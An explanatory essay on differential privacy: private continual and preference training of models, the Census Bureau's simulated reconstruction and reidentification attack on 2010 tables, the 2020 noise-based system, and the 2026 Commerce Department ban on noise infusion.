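In *Continual and Sliding Window Release for Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Watson, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) designed algorithms that release a new model at every time step, based on a recent window of data. They prove that the privacy loss on any record stays below a fixed ε however long the series runs, and that the models remain close to the best achievable accuracy. Their experiments used handwritten digits and data about scientific publications, so they provide little evidence about large language models.

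*Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger network, an image classifier that learns new categories in successive updates. Each image belongs to only one update, so the privacy guarantee of ε = 3 for each update also holds for the whole series, though not for a person whose photographs appear in several updates.

They first looked at why private LoRA updates work badly in series. If training adds noise to both of LoRA's small matrices, *B* and *A*, the error in their product is

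(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) − BA = Bξ_A + ξ_B A + ξ_B ξ_A,

where the last term comes from the two kinds of noise multiplying each other. Their method, DP-SPA, fixes *A* during each update and trains only *B*, which leaves just ξ_B A. It takes half the directions in *A* from earlier private updates and half from the public base model. Neither choice uses the private data again, so neither adds to the privacy loss. The method also shrinks new changes along directions that earlier updates relied on heavily.

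The table shows the final accuracy over all 200 categories of one image collection, with an ε of 3, when the developer splits the same data into five, ten or twenty updates.

| Method | 5 updates | 10 updates | 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private LoRA, both matrices trained | 62.48% | 56.86% | 45.83% |
| Private LoRA, *A* fixed | 71.66% | 68.55% | 64.54% |
| DP-SPA | 75.45% | 71.85% | 68.14% |

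With DP-SPA, accuracy fell by about 3.6 percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. This resembles the slow growth of error in private running sums, but three measurements are too few to establish a rule. Some of the loss is ordinary forgetting, which also affects models trained without differential privacy.

Private training makes the forgetting worse. In a series of twenty updates on another image collection, standard private LoRA learned new categories about as well as ordinary training. Fifteen updates later, however, its accuracy on the early categories was 44.20%, compared with 51.17% for ordinary training. If language models behave similarly, a private update on customer data could weaken earlier safety training more than an ordinary update would, and the developer would need to test for that.

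### Why a safety change still shows

DP-SGD scales its noise to the largest effect one example can have on an update. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and a batch contains 1,000 examples of such refusals. Clipping limits each example's gradient to a length of 1. If each clipped gradient has a component of 0.1 in the same direction, these components sum to 100. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction would hide whether any particular example was in the batch, but it would barely change the sum.

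Google describes the same property in VaultGemma. Sinha and McKenna write that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in a single training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. The information in a safety change appears in many sequences, so anyone who asks both versions about nerve agents can see that one now refuses.

Private preference training works on the same principle. In direct preference optimisation, a common form of safety training, the model sees two answers to a prompt and learns to favour the one that a person preferred. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only the person's choice and treat the prompt and both answers as public. They note that reversing a choice changes the gradient only along one known line, so they add randomness only there. In ordinary training,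 an example on which the model is still undecided pushes it towards the preferred answer with a strength of 0.5. With an ε of 1, their method, PrivDPO, instead pushes with a strength of 1.08 towards the preferred answer 73% of the time and equally hard away from it 27% of the time. The average is still

0.73 × 1.08 − 0.27 × 1.08 ≈ 0.5.

No single example's effect on the model reliably reveals what an annotator chose, but over thousands of examples the model learns the general preference. The method reportedly works on models with up to 32 billion parameters without a notable loss of quality. It can keep an annotator's political or moral judgements private while the model's behaviour changes as intended.

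Differential privacy can also protect details in safety data, such as a dangerous procedure that appears in only one of the harmful requests. But it would not reliably hide "phishing" if hundreds of requests mentioned it. The model-diffing experiments used models trained without differential privacy, so they don't show how much the noise would obscure fainter traces of this kind.

The argument is weaker if the model must learn the change from only a few examples. Suppose a developer has ten examples of a newly discovered jailbreak to block, each protected with an ε of 0.1. Together they have an ε of 1, so adding them can make the model at most 2.7 times as likely to block the jailbreak, ignoring δ. The guarantee then hides the change only by preventing the model from learning it.

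Differential privacy also kept models from learning rare facts in experiments with weaker guarantees. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, in 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. With an ε of 13 or less, the model did not learn even the facts repeated that often. The email addresses that Noor and colleagues repeated 50 times did not appear in their model's output either. A developer could write thousands of variations on the ten examples so that the model learns the patch despite the noise, but then the change would be visible again.

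Some cases between these extremes may be exceptions. The facts and addresses were new to the models, whereas a safety-trained model can already refuse requests and may need only a little more training to refuse another kind. A small patch might therefore take effect even in a privately trained model. With an ε of 8 for each record, the guarantee for ten examples is far too weak to rule out this effect or to hide it.

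## The census record: reconstructing the 2010 responses

A developer who has released ten versions of a model has made ten releases from overlapping data. The US Census Bureau made more than 150 billion releases from the 2010 census alone, if each published statistic counts as one. The census counted 308,745,538 people, and the bureau published tables about them for areas as small as a census block, which is typically bounded by features such as roads or streams. About 6.2 million blocks were inhabited, some by only one person.

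States use block counts to draw voting districts, so the Census Bureau can't simply stop publishing them. But Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code forbids it to publish anything from which "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified.

### Swapped households and published tables

The bureau's main protection in 2010 was swapping, which it had also used in 1990 and 2000. Before producing its tables, it exchanged pairs of similar households between different places in the same state. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) explains that unusual households had a higher chance of being swapped. A family that stood out on its block might therefore appear in another block's tables, so an outsider could never be sure that a record was in the right place. The bureau has not published its swap rate or exact method, so *Evaluating the Impacts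 of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) had to imitate the procedure using officials' public statements.

The bureau then released data from the swapped file in two forms. It published individual records for only a 10% sample, blurred some of the values and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It also published tables of totals for every block, counted from the swapped records with no further protection. Statistical agencies had worked this way for half a century because they assumed that combining people's records into totals would keep individuals from being identified.

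Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested on behalf of the Census Bureau whether an outsider could turn its published tables back into records. If so, the bureau had in effect published a file that its own rules kept confidential.

### The simulated attack

The researchers chose 34 of the published tables, which contain about five billion statistics on sex, age, race and ethnicity. (In the census, ethnicity means only whether a person is Hispanic.) Some tables give statistics for each block, while others give ages in single years but only for census tracts, which usually have a few thousand residents.

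The reconstruction turned every statistic into an equation. The unknowns are the numbers of residents with each combination of characteristics, such as White, non-Hispanic women aged 25 to 29. If a table shows four White residents on a block, the unknowns for all the combinations that include "White" must add up to four. Each unknown must also be a whole number because it counts people. For each tract, commercial optimisation software then searched for a set of records that satisfied all the equations. Dinur and Nissim had shown in 2003 that such attacks were possible in theory, but no national statistical agency had demonstrated one on this scale.

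Part of the reconstruction was trivial because two of the block tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups. These groups are single years up to 21 and mostly wider after that. The software only had to work out race, ethnicity, and the exact ages of people over 21.

### A block of three people

Suppose a block has three residents, and the bureau publishes these counts:

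- by sex and age, one man aged 30 to 34, one woman aged 30 to 34 and one girl aged 7
- by race, two Asian residents and one White resident
- by race for adults only, one Asian and one White
- by race for females only, one Asian and one White
- no Hispanic residents

None of these tables gives any one person's race. Let *m*, *w* and *g* stand for the man, the woman and the girl, with a value of 1 for Asian and 0 for White. The three race tables then become

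m + w + g = 2,

m + w = 1,

w + g = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *g* = 1, and subtracting the third from the first gives *m* = 1, so *w* = 0. The only solution is that the man and the girl are Asian and the woman is White. Subtracting one payroll figure from another revealed the newcomer's salary in the same way.

The records still have no names. But an attacker with a marketing list may know that a 32-year-old man lives at an address on this block. He is the only man on the block in his age group, so the attacker knows what he told the census about his race and ethnicity.

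Leaving out the table for females would protect the adults, because either could then be the White one, but not the girl, who is Asian in both solutions.

Reconstructing larger blocks works the same way but takes more equations. Abowd and colleagues give the example of a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, where the tables match only one possible set of 16 records. One of those records belongs to a White, non-Hispanic man aged 67 to 69, the only male resident of that age.

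### How much the tables gave away

A set of records that fits the tables may still be wrong if other sets fit too. The researchers had the software calculate the largest share of a block's records that could differ between any two solutions. If the share is zero, there is only one solution, and it must match the swapped file. They found this for 70% of inhabited blocks, which had 97 million residents. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the swapped file. These figures use age groups rather than exact ages. Calculating them requires no confidential data, so an attacker could do it too.

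An earlier run without two of the 34 tables had found a single solution for 65% of blocks, with 82.9 million residents. Those two tables only count residents by race, one for everybody and one for adults, but adding them made the records of another 14.3 million people certain.

The proof applies to the swapped file, which differs slightly from the original census responses. With ages grouped, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched the original responses, compared with 96.4% of the records in the swapped file. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, both figures were 74.0%, because the bureau had swapped more households in small blocks. Aggregating responses therefore gave hardly any protection, but swapping gave some where people were most exposed.

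### Putting names to the records

The researchers tried two files of names. They compiled one from names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. Only 106.3 million of its 286.7 million usable records agreed with the census on the person's identity, block, sex and age group. They took the other from the census itself, leaving out race and ethnicity, to represent an attacker with excellent information.

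The researchers used two files of people, one commercial and one from the census. They linked each person to a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and copied the race and ethnicity from that record. Then they checked the results against the confidential responses. The commercial file produced 166.1 million links, of which 41.2% were correct. The census file produced 267.8 million, of which 77.9% were correct.

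An earlier version of the second test put confirmed reidentifications at 179 million, or 58% of the population. The bureau cited that figure in court in 2021, and it became the focus of the dispute.

### How much is guesswork

A large number of correct matches is not impressive if guessing would produce nearly as many. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that the bureau had never made this comparison. It had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real resident of the block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from the national population. A randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody on a block 52.6% of the time. Guessing each block's most common race and ethnicity would be right for 77.8% of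 people, so random guesses would match on all four characteristics about

0.526 × 0.778 ≈ 41%

of the time.

Abowd and colleagues object that this simulation let many guesses match the same resident, whereas their method uses each resident only once. But their own comparison largely supports the critics on the national totals. Using the commercial file, they kept the links but guessed the most common race and ethnicity on each block. These guesses were right 45.9% of the time, more often than the reconstruction. With the better file, they were right 76.6% of the time, only slightly less often than the reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* calls such guessing a "non-attack" because it uses only the inferences that census data is supposed to allow.

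The totals are a poor measure of privacy in any case. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020. Anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, and would be just as confident if that resident had never answered the census. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach of confidentiality only if it depends on the person's own response, an idea that differential privacy is also based on.

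They therefore looked at people who lived on blocks with only one solution, were the only resident of their sex and age group, and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. Without such a person's response, there would be no record to link to them. The table shows how often each method gave the right race and ethnicity when it found a link.

| Source of race and ethnicity | Commercial name file | Census name file |
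|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| The swapped file itself | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's residents | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Chance cannot explain this result, which is the strongest evidence that the 2010 tables exposed individuals. Even with the census name file, though, the attack found links for only 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people described as vulnerable in the paper's summary, and it was correct for 2.3 million. With the commercial file, it was correct for 560,000. The swapped file yields the same 2.4 million links, so swapping had probably moved most of the people the attack couldn't link to different blocks. Swapping hid more than a quarter of the most exposed people but did almost nothing for the rest.

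More swapping would have helped, but not enough. Even with half of all households swapped, the attack was right about three-quarters of the time for people who stood out.

In an earlier experiment, swapping half the households lowered the match rate only from 44.6% to 42.7%, which Ruggles and Van Riper took as a sign that most matches were accidental. But the later paper matches each resident only once, and there agreement on all characteristics, including exact age, was 46.8% with 5% of households swapped and 32.7% with half of them swapped, so many of the matches did depend on the real data.

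The bureau's accuracy on small blocks is also hard to explain by chance. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, Ruggles and Van Riper's random guesses got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the bureau's reconstruction got all four characteristics right in just over 20% of cases. They suggest that the bureau was guessing an exact age within a five-year group, which would succeed about one time in five. But that explanation assumes that the rest of the record was already correct. They write that anyone can rearrange one of the published tables into nearly perfect individual records, apart from exact ages, but they dispute that this threatens anyone's privacy.

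### When many reconstructions fit

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that the bureau picked one reconstruction out of a practically infinite number. His example is a tract in Laramie County, Wyoming, where 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 live on nine blocks. The tract table shows that one is 25, seven are 26, two are 27, two are 28 and one is 29. The block tables give only their age group, so the number of ways to assign the ages is

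13! / (7! × 2! × 2!) = 308,880.

All of them fit the published tables.

Muralidhar then made ten random reconstructions of all 338 men in this age group and matched each one to an invented file of identities. On average, two reconstructions gave the same identity to only 16% of the records, and no record kept the same identity in all ten. On one block with ten of these men, every man received at least three different combinations of race and ethnicity. Muralidhar concludes that the claim of 179 million reidentifications rests on a single reconstruction, and that any other reconstruction would refute it.

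The argument is right about exact ages, but the later proof of unique solutions doesn't depend on them. All ten reconstructions have the same number of men of each race and ethnicity in this age group on every block. They differ only in which man is 26 and which is 27. This matters when several men of different races share an age group on one block, because the attacker can't tell them apart, but not when a man is the only one in his age group, as was the case on 26 of the blocks. Across the ten reconstructions, such a man's record was matched either to him or to no one, and an attacker who matched on age group would have found him every time.

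Muralidhar's objection therefore undermines the claim that an attacker could confidently identify 179 million people. It does not affect the 95% figure, because that figure covers only people who are alone in their age group on blocks with one solution.

Even when many datasets fit the published tables, an attacker may be able to tell which reconstructed records to trust. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, run a randomised reconstruction many times and rank the records by how often they appear. Each run starts with random records and adjusts them until their statistics come close to the published ones. If the runs were a fair sample of all the datasets that could have produced the tables, a record that appeared in 90% of them would have about a 90% chance of being real. The researchers have no proof that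 the sample is fair, so the ranking can order records by confidence but does not give reliable probabilities.

They tested it on synthetic records that the bureau had designed to resemble the 2010 data. In one test, they took a tract from each state and ignored which block people lived on. They kept the top-ranked records, half as many as there were distinct records in the tract, and on average about 90% of them were actually in the tract. The ranking clearly beat guesses based on the makeup of the county, state or country. It did not beat guesses based on half of the tract's own residents unless the attack started from that information too. All the experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

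The records that confidence-ranked reconstruction ranks highest are mostly the least revealing. In *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests and found that the top-ranked records were those shared by the most people. About 10% of records in the tested blocks were unique, and these did not rank near the top. Knowing that a common record is real doesn't identify any of the people it describes.

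In a published reply, Dick and colleagues argued that having the same record as someone else does not always protect a person. If two married men of the same age, race and education also have the same income, an attacker who recovers their record learns what both of them earn. Sánchez and colleagues answer that this works only if everyone else who fits the description has that income too, and that the reconstructions contain many false records that would confuse the attacker. The argument is also harder to make for large groups, because if dozens of neighbours share a fact, an attacker could probably infer it about any one of them without that person's response. The ranking shows that the lack of a unique solution does not guarantee privacy, but it is weak evidence about the people most at risk.

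### Whether the exposure matters

Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would bother with such an attack, since the census collects a few basic characteristics that are often available from voter registration or property records. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, adds that nobody outside the bureau is known to have used published census data to reveal an identified person's responses. This is a fair point about actual harm, though a successful attacker would have little reason to announce it. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) still found "lingering questions" about the simulated attack.

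An outsider also can't check most inferences, since any record might have been swapped. This protected respondents as long as nobody knew how often swapping made an inference wrong. The bureau published the 95% figure to make its case, which told attackers how far they could trust their results.

Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration. Other 2010 tables could help reveal whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage, whether a child is adopted, or whether more people live in a home than the lease allows. They did not try to reconstruct households, so their experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could learn these things.

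Liu, Xiao and colleagues (*Generate-then-Verify*, 2025) tried to reconstruct records from the household tables, again using synthetic records as the ground truth. These tables describe ten characteristics of each household, such as its size, whether it rents, and the age and race of its head. With so many characteristics, the tables did not determine a complete set of records for any block tested.

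The researchers also tested what they could establish about single households. For each block, they generated 100 solutions and kept only the claims that held in all of them, such as "exactly one household here is a renting couple with a child". They then used the software to search for a solution in which the claim was false. If none existed, the claim had to be true, just as the girl in the block of three had to be Asian even without the last table. In about 40% of blocks, they could single out at least one household with certainty by eight of its ten characteristics. With six characteristics, the share rose to more than 80%. Even when the published tables contain too little information to reconstruct a whole block, they can therefore still expose some of the people in it.

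## The census record: differential privacy in 2020 and the 2026 ban on noise

After the simulated attack on its 2010 tables, the Census Bureau had to either publish much less about small places or find a better way to protect the people there. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines writes that the bureau tried several methods and chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because, of the methods that stopped the attack, it kept the statistics most useful. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned differential privacy for future statistics, along with swapping and most other methods that rely on random changes.

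### How the 2020 system worked

The bureau left three counts exact: the population of each state, the number of housing units on each block, and the number of occupied prisons, dormitories, nursing homes and similar places on each block. The noise therefore had no effect on how many seats each state got in Congress, but it did affect the published population of every county, town and block. For people who draw voting districts, this was the biggest difference from 2010, when swapping had left each block's total population and number of adults unchanged.

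The software, called the TopDown algorithm, first counted the national population by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and whether a person was of voting age, and added noise to the counts. It then did the same for states, counties, census tracts, block groups and blocks. For the redistricting tables, the bureau set a total privacy loss of ρ = 2.56 for data about people and divided it among the six levels. (ρ is the measure that adds up from one release to the next.) The last column shows what the standard deviation of the noise, 1/√(2ρ), would have been if the bureau had used a level's whole share on a single count.

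| Level | Share of ρ | Noise in a single count |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 2.8 people |
| State | 35.1% | 0.7 |
| County | 10.9% | 1.3 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 1.1 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 0.8 |
| Block | 4.0% | 2.2 |

The actual noise was larger, because each share had to cover many counts, but it did not depend on a place's population. An error of a few people that makes no practical difference in a county of 50,000 can make the figures for a block of ten useless. The bureau gave blocks a small share because it expected users to combine them into districts and neighbourhoods, where many of the errors cancel out.

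The block level's small share of the privacy budget also means that people have more protection against some attacks than the total budget suggests. If an attacker knows everything about a person except which block of a block group she lives on, only the block-level noise hides her block. The ρ for that level is about 0.10, which converts to an ε of about 3.2 at the bureau's δ of one in ten billion. Her race is less protected because the tables count race at every level.

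### Removing negative counts

Noise can turn a count of zero into minus two. The bureau wanted ordinary tables, so the software searched for non-negative whole numbers that added up to the figures for the level above and were as close as possible to the noisy counts. This step, called post-processing, causes no further privacy loss because it uses only the noisy counts and the numbers the bureau had already decided to keep exact, but it does introduce a bias.

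Suppose a tract has 100 members of some group, ten on each of ten blocks, and another 90 blocks where none live. The noise adds two to half the blocks in each set and subtracts two from the others, so half of the empty blocks now show two people and half show minus two. The counts must be adjusted to total 100 again with no negative numbers. The closest solution (by squared distance) subtracts 1.64 from each positive count and sets the rest to zero. The ten blocks where the group lives then average 8.4 members instead of 10, and the adjusted counts place about 16 of the 100 people on blocks where the group does not live.

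The first test of the system, in 2019, produced some extreme errors. Kalawao County in Hawaii had 90 residents in 2010 but 716 in the test data. The bureau spent much of the next two years improving the post-processing.

In *There’s a simple solution to the latest census fight*, Dwork, Greenwood and King (2021) asked the bureau to also publish the noisy counts from before this step. These counts contain impossible values, but their errors average zero and follow a known distribution, so researchers can account for them. The bureau published the counts in 2023.

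### Several releases from one census

The bureau published the 2020 results in stages and kept an account of the privacy loss for each.

| Release | Date | ρ, people | ρ, housing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistricting data | August 2021 | 2.56 | 0.07 |
| Demographic and housing tables | May 2023 | 4.96 | 7.70 |

For the first release, the bureau announced an ε of 19.61, the sum of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. The ρ values for both releases add up to 15.29, or an ε of about 53. In 2023 and 2024, the bureau released tables about detailed ethnic groups and about the members of households, with additional budgets.

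These totals provide almost no formal guarantee. Even an ε of 17.14 would allow an attacker who started at 50% confidence to reach more than 99.99999%. Desfontaines acknowledges that the bureau chose its settings to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to provide a rock-solid guarantee. Under this accounting, the bureau still had to treat each release as an addition to the earlier ones. The bureau also made the second release agree with the first wherever they overlapped, so users did not get two conflicting counts of the same people.

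Before choosing the 2020 settings, the bureau issued six rounds of demonstration files so that users could see how the noise would affect the data. It made the files by running the new system on the 2010 responses. Users could therefore compare the results with the published 2010 tables, and the trials used none of the privacy budget for the 2020 responses. Each file released more data about people who had answered in 2010, though the original tables had already exposed far more.

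According to *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, the bureau issued one of the last rounds on April 28, 2021, and gave the public a month to comment. That round contained one version with an ε of 4.5 and another with an ε of 12.2. After the comments, the bureau raised ε to 19.61.

### Objections, lawsuits and changes

The sharpest criticism of the April files came from Christopher Kenny and colleagues, who study redistricting. They found that the system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts. This fits how post-processing works, since removing negative counts adds more people to homogeneous precincts, which have more empty categories. They also argued that the noise made it impossible to draw districts of truly equal population, as courts require.

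Their third objection was that the system did not protect privacy. Using voters' names and addresses, they could predict a person's race as accurately from the noisy data as from the 2010 tables. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a reply by experts on differential privacy and cryptography, says that treating such a prediction as a privacy violation is a common but serious mistake, because the prediction does not depend on the person's own census response. The reply is right about privacy, but it does not refute the findings about precincts.

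The Markup reported that many states and civil rights groups also thought the changes had damaged the census and affected minorities most. Slow Boring's *Privacy concerns are breaking the Census* argues that the bureau was distorting counts of rural and minority populations for minimal gain, since private companies already know much more about people than the census asks.

The bureau responded mainly by allowing more privacy loss, raising the privacy-loss budget from 12.2 to 19.61. It used the increase largely to make figures more accurate for race and ethnicity and for the areas used in redistricting. One target was to keep the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population within five percentage points of the original count at least 95% of the time in areas with at least 500 people. The bureau also advised users not to rely on figures for single blocks. For comparison, its follow-up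 survey estimated that the 2020 census had missed about 5% of Hispanic residents, an error that no choice of privacy method could have removed.

Some of the lasting irritation comes from not knowing which figures to believe. A reader of Scott Aaronson's blog noticed in 2026 that the census reports 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic village in New York, and could not tell whether they were real residents, mistakes on the forms or noise. Nobody could have been sure about such a figure in 2010 either, because of swapping, but the bureau had not drawn attention to it. The new numbers were less accurate than the old ones, and Desfontaines thinks much of the anger arose because their inaccuracy was also much easier to see.

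Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the bureau from using differential privacy in the redistricting data. Sixteen other states supported the suit, according to Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The court refused to block the system, and Alabama later dropped the case. States then drew their districts using the noisy data. Georgetown CCF also points out that the last redistricting data without noise dates from 1980 and had much less detail on race and geography and no separate count of adults.

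In a second challenge, America First Legal sued in 2025 to force the bureau to issue new 2020 results. The group was co-founded by Stephen Miller, now President Trump's deputy chief of staff. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that a three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late. The group refiled, and the case continues against another of the bureau's statistical techniques. Neither lawsuit produced a ruling that differential privacy was unlawful.

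### The order of June 4, 2026

The bureau had meanwhile begun planning for 2030. According to the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, a working group compared ten approaches, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping. The group agreed that noise with a formal privacy guarantee was the best way to protect total population counts.

The order overruled this choice. The Commerce Department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, covers everything published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It sorts the methods of disclosure control into three categories:

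- Coarsening means publishing less detail, for instance by rounding, by combining groups or by giving ranges. This is now the preferred method for every product.
- Suppression means withholding particular values. The agencies may use it only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.
- Noise infusion means adding random values to the data. The agencies may not use it at all.

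The order names accurate and objective information as the department's primary goal. It does not change the confidentiality laws, and it states that it should not be read as conflicting with them. It took effect immediately, and Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the public had no opportunity to comment.

A department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but gave no examples when asked. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also refers to concerns that noise made the figures less accurate and less trustworthy.

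The objection to noise has some merit. Someone who finds a blank cell or an age range in a table knows that information is missing, but cannot tell from a count of 17 that noise was added. Census respondents may also reasonably expect the government to publish what they told it. Still, because the bureau publishes the method and its settings, users can calculate the likely size of the errors from differential privacy, which they could never do with swapping.

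The order also does not guarantee more accurate numbers. Suppose three members of a small ethnic group live on each of 100 blocks. Rounding to the nearest ten gives zero for every block, so anyone who adds up the blocks gets zero instead of 300. Random noise with a standard deviation of three would make the individual blocks just as unreliable, but the total would typically be off by only about 30. The bureau could publish a separate total for the whole area, but each extra total gives an attacker another equation to use in reconstructing individual records.

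### The breweries of North Bend and South Bend

This is the main technical point of *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a protest published on Aaronson's blog in July and signed by six other researchers. One of them, John Abowd, was the bureau's chief scientist and led its adoption of differential privacy for the 2020 census.

Dwork and her co-signers start from an example by Nathan Goldschlag about County Business Patterns, the bureau's statistics on local businesses. If a county has one brewery, anyone who sees the number of brewery workers in the county learns that firm's size. If it has two, each owner can subtract her own staff from the total to get her competitor's. The signers show how combining the breweries with other firms, the obvious remedy, can fail.

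Their county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The brewery in North Bend and the bottling company in South Bend are publicly owned. No published figure covers fewer than two firms. Let *n* and *s* be the number of employees at the North Bend and South Bend breweries, and *m* and *t* the number at the two towns' bottling companies. With invented staff numbers, the published totals might be:

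| Published total | Firms | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A: beer businesses in North Bend | n + m | 17 |
| B: beer businesses in South Bend | s + t | 29 |
| C: brewing in the county | n + s | 32 |
| D: bottling in the county | m + t | 14 |
| E: publicly owned beer businesses | n + t | 21 |

The first four totals do not reveal any firm's size, because the fourth follows from the others (17 + 29 − 32 = 14) and three equations cannot settle four unknowns. The fifth total changes this. C and E together count the North Bend brewery twice and each of the South Bend firms once. Subtracting B removes the South Bend firms:

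2n = C + E − B = 32 + 21 − 29 = 24.

The North Bend brewery therefore has 12 employees. Subtracting 12 from A, C and E gives 5, 20 and 9 for the other three firms. An attacker needs no inside knowledge to do this, and each of the five totals would have passed if checked alone.

Rounding is also coarsening, and it helps here, but less than one might expect. If the bureau rounds every total to the nearest ten, it publishes 20, 30, 30, 10 and 20. From A, B, C and E, an attacker can work out that the brewery has between 3 and 16 employees. Adding D narrows this to between 8 and 16. D was redundant while the totals were exact, but it adds information once they are rounded, because each total is rounded separately.

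Suppression has a similar weakness. If a table gives a county's total employment and the figure for every industry except brewing, anyone can calculate the missing figure. The agency has to suppress at least one more number to protect the first, and a large set of overlapping tables requires many of these extra suppressions.

Coarsening can still protect people if the bureau publishes so few totals, or such rough ones, that the equations no longer identify anyone. Most of the bureau's economic indicators already rely on suppression, and the order does not affect them. But the example shows why the bureau would have to check all the tables together, and why it could not keep publishing block data as detailed as in 2010 or 2020 with these methods alone.

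Dwork and her co-signers also accuse the government of acting for political reasons. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that under differential privacy "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. The law forbids the bureau to publish anything that would reveal an individual's status. The quotation is good evidence of what one influential group wanted, but the order does not mention citizenship, and bureau officials have denied that it has political aims.

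### What the bureau's leaders said

Officials gave their fullest public explanation of the order on August 2, at a statistics conference in Boston. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the acting director, George Cook, called the order a "fairly blunt statement" that the bureau would publish more or less what it collected. The officials also said that their view of confidentiality had not changed, and that the bureau would still withdraw a record if someone could reidentify the person in a product.

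Keeping both promises means publishing less detail about small places and groups. Michael Hawes, who chaired the session, told the audience that consequences were unavoidable.

Accounts of the session differ on how much data will disappear. Hart, who attended, reports that the bureau is not discontinuing any product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), relying on audience members' notes, reports that officials confirmed the loss of entire datasets. Both may be partly right, since a series can continue under the same name after losing many of its tables.

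The bureau's rules for applying the order, updated on July 31, treat swapping as noise. They also prohibit synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the real ones) as the final protection for a published product. However, they allow probabilistic rounding in some products, with case-by-case approval. This method might round a count of 7 down to 5 with 60% probability and up to 10 with 40% probability, so the result is right on average. Mathematically, that is the same as adding a random −2 or +3. The rules do not allow it for the 2030 census, where a random method would be most useful.

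The order also exempts anything already published, including the 2020 census, and the bureau can keep using internal files that contain noise as long as it adds no more. The bureau's statistics on jobs and commuting use unemployment insurance records from the states. About a dozen of the agreements with states require noise, so the bureau will continue to add it until the states agree to a change.

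Even some critics of the 2020 system oppose the ban, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a paper by the Association of Public Data Users (APDU). They wanted less noise in the small-area data and may now get no such data at all. APDU gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants.

### The delayed survey and the plans for 2030

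The order's first visible effect was on the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households each year about income, housing, language and dozens of other subjects. In 2025 the bureau had scheduled the one-year results for September 11. On August 4, 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a release date because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. A month later, more than 100 businesses, charities and universities asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to postpone the order, as The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026) reports.

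The results came out on October 29, about seven weeks later in the year than the previous set. Census State Data Centers (2026) shared an analysis describing them as the survey's first release under the new policy. These tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a simpler set. The five-year results will be a harder test of the policy because they cover much smaller places. On December 4 the Census Bureau said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. It does not expect the survey to comply fully with the order until 2029.

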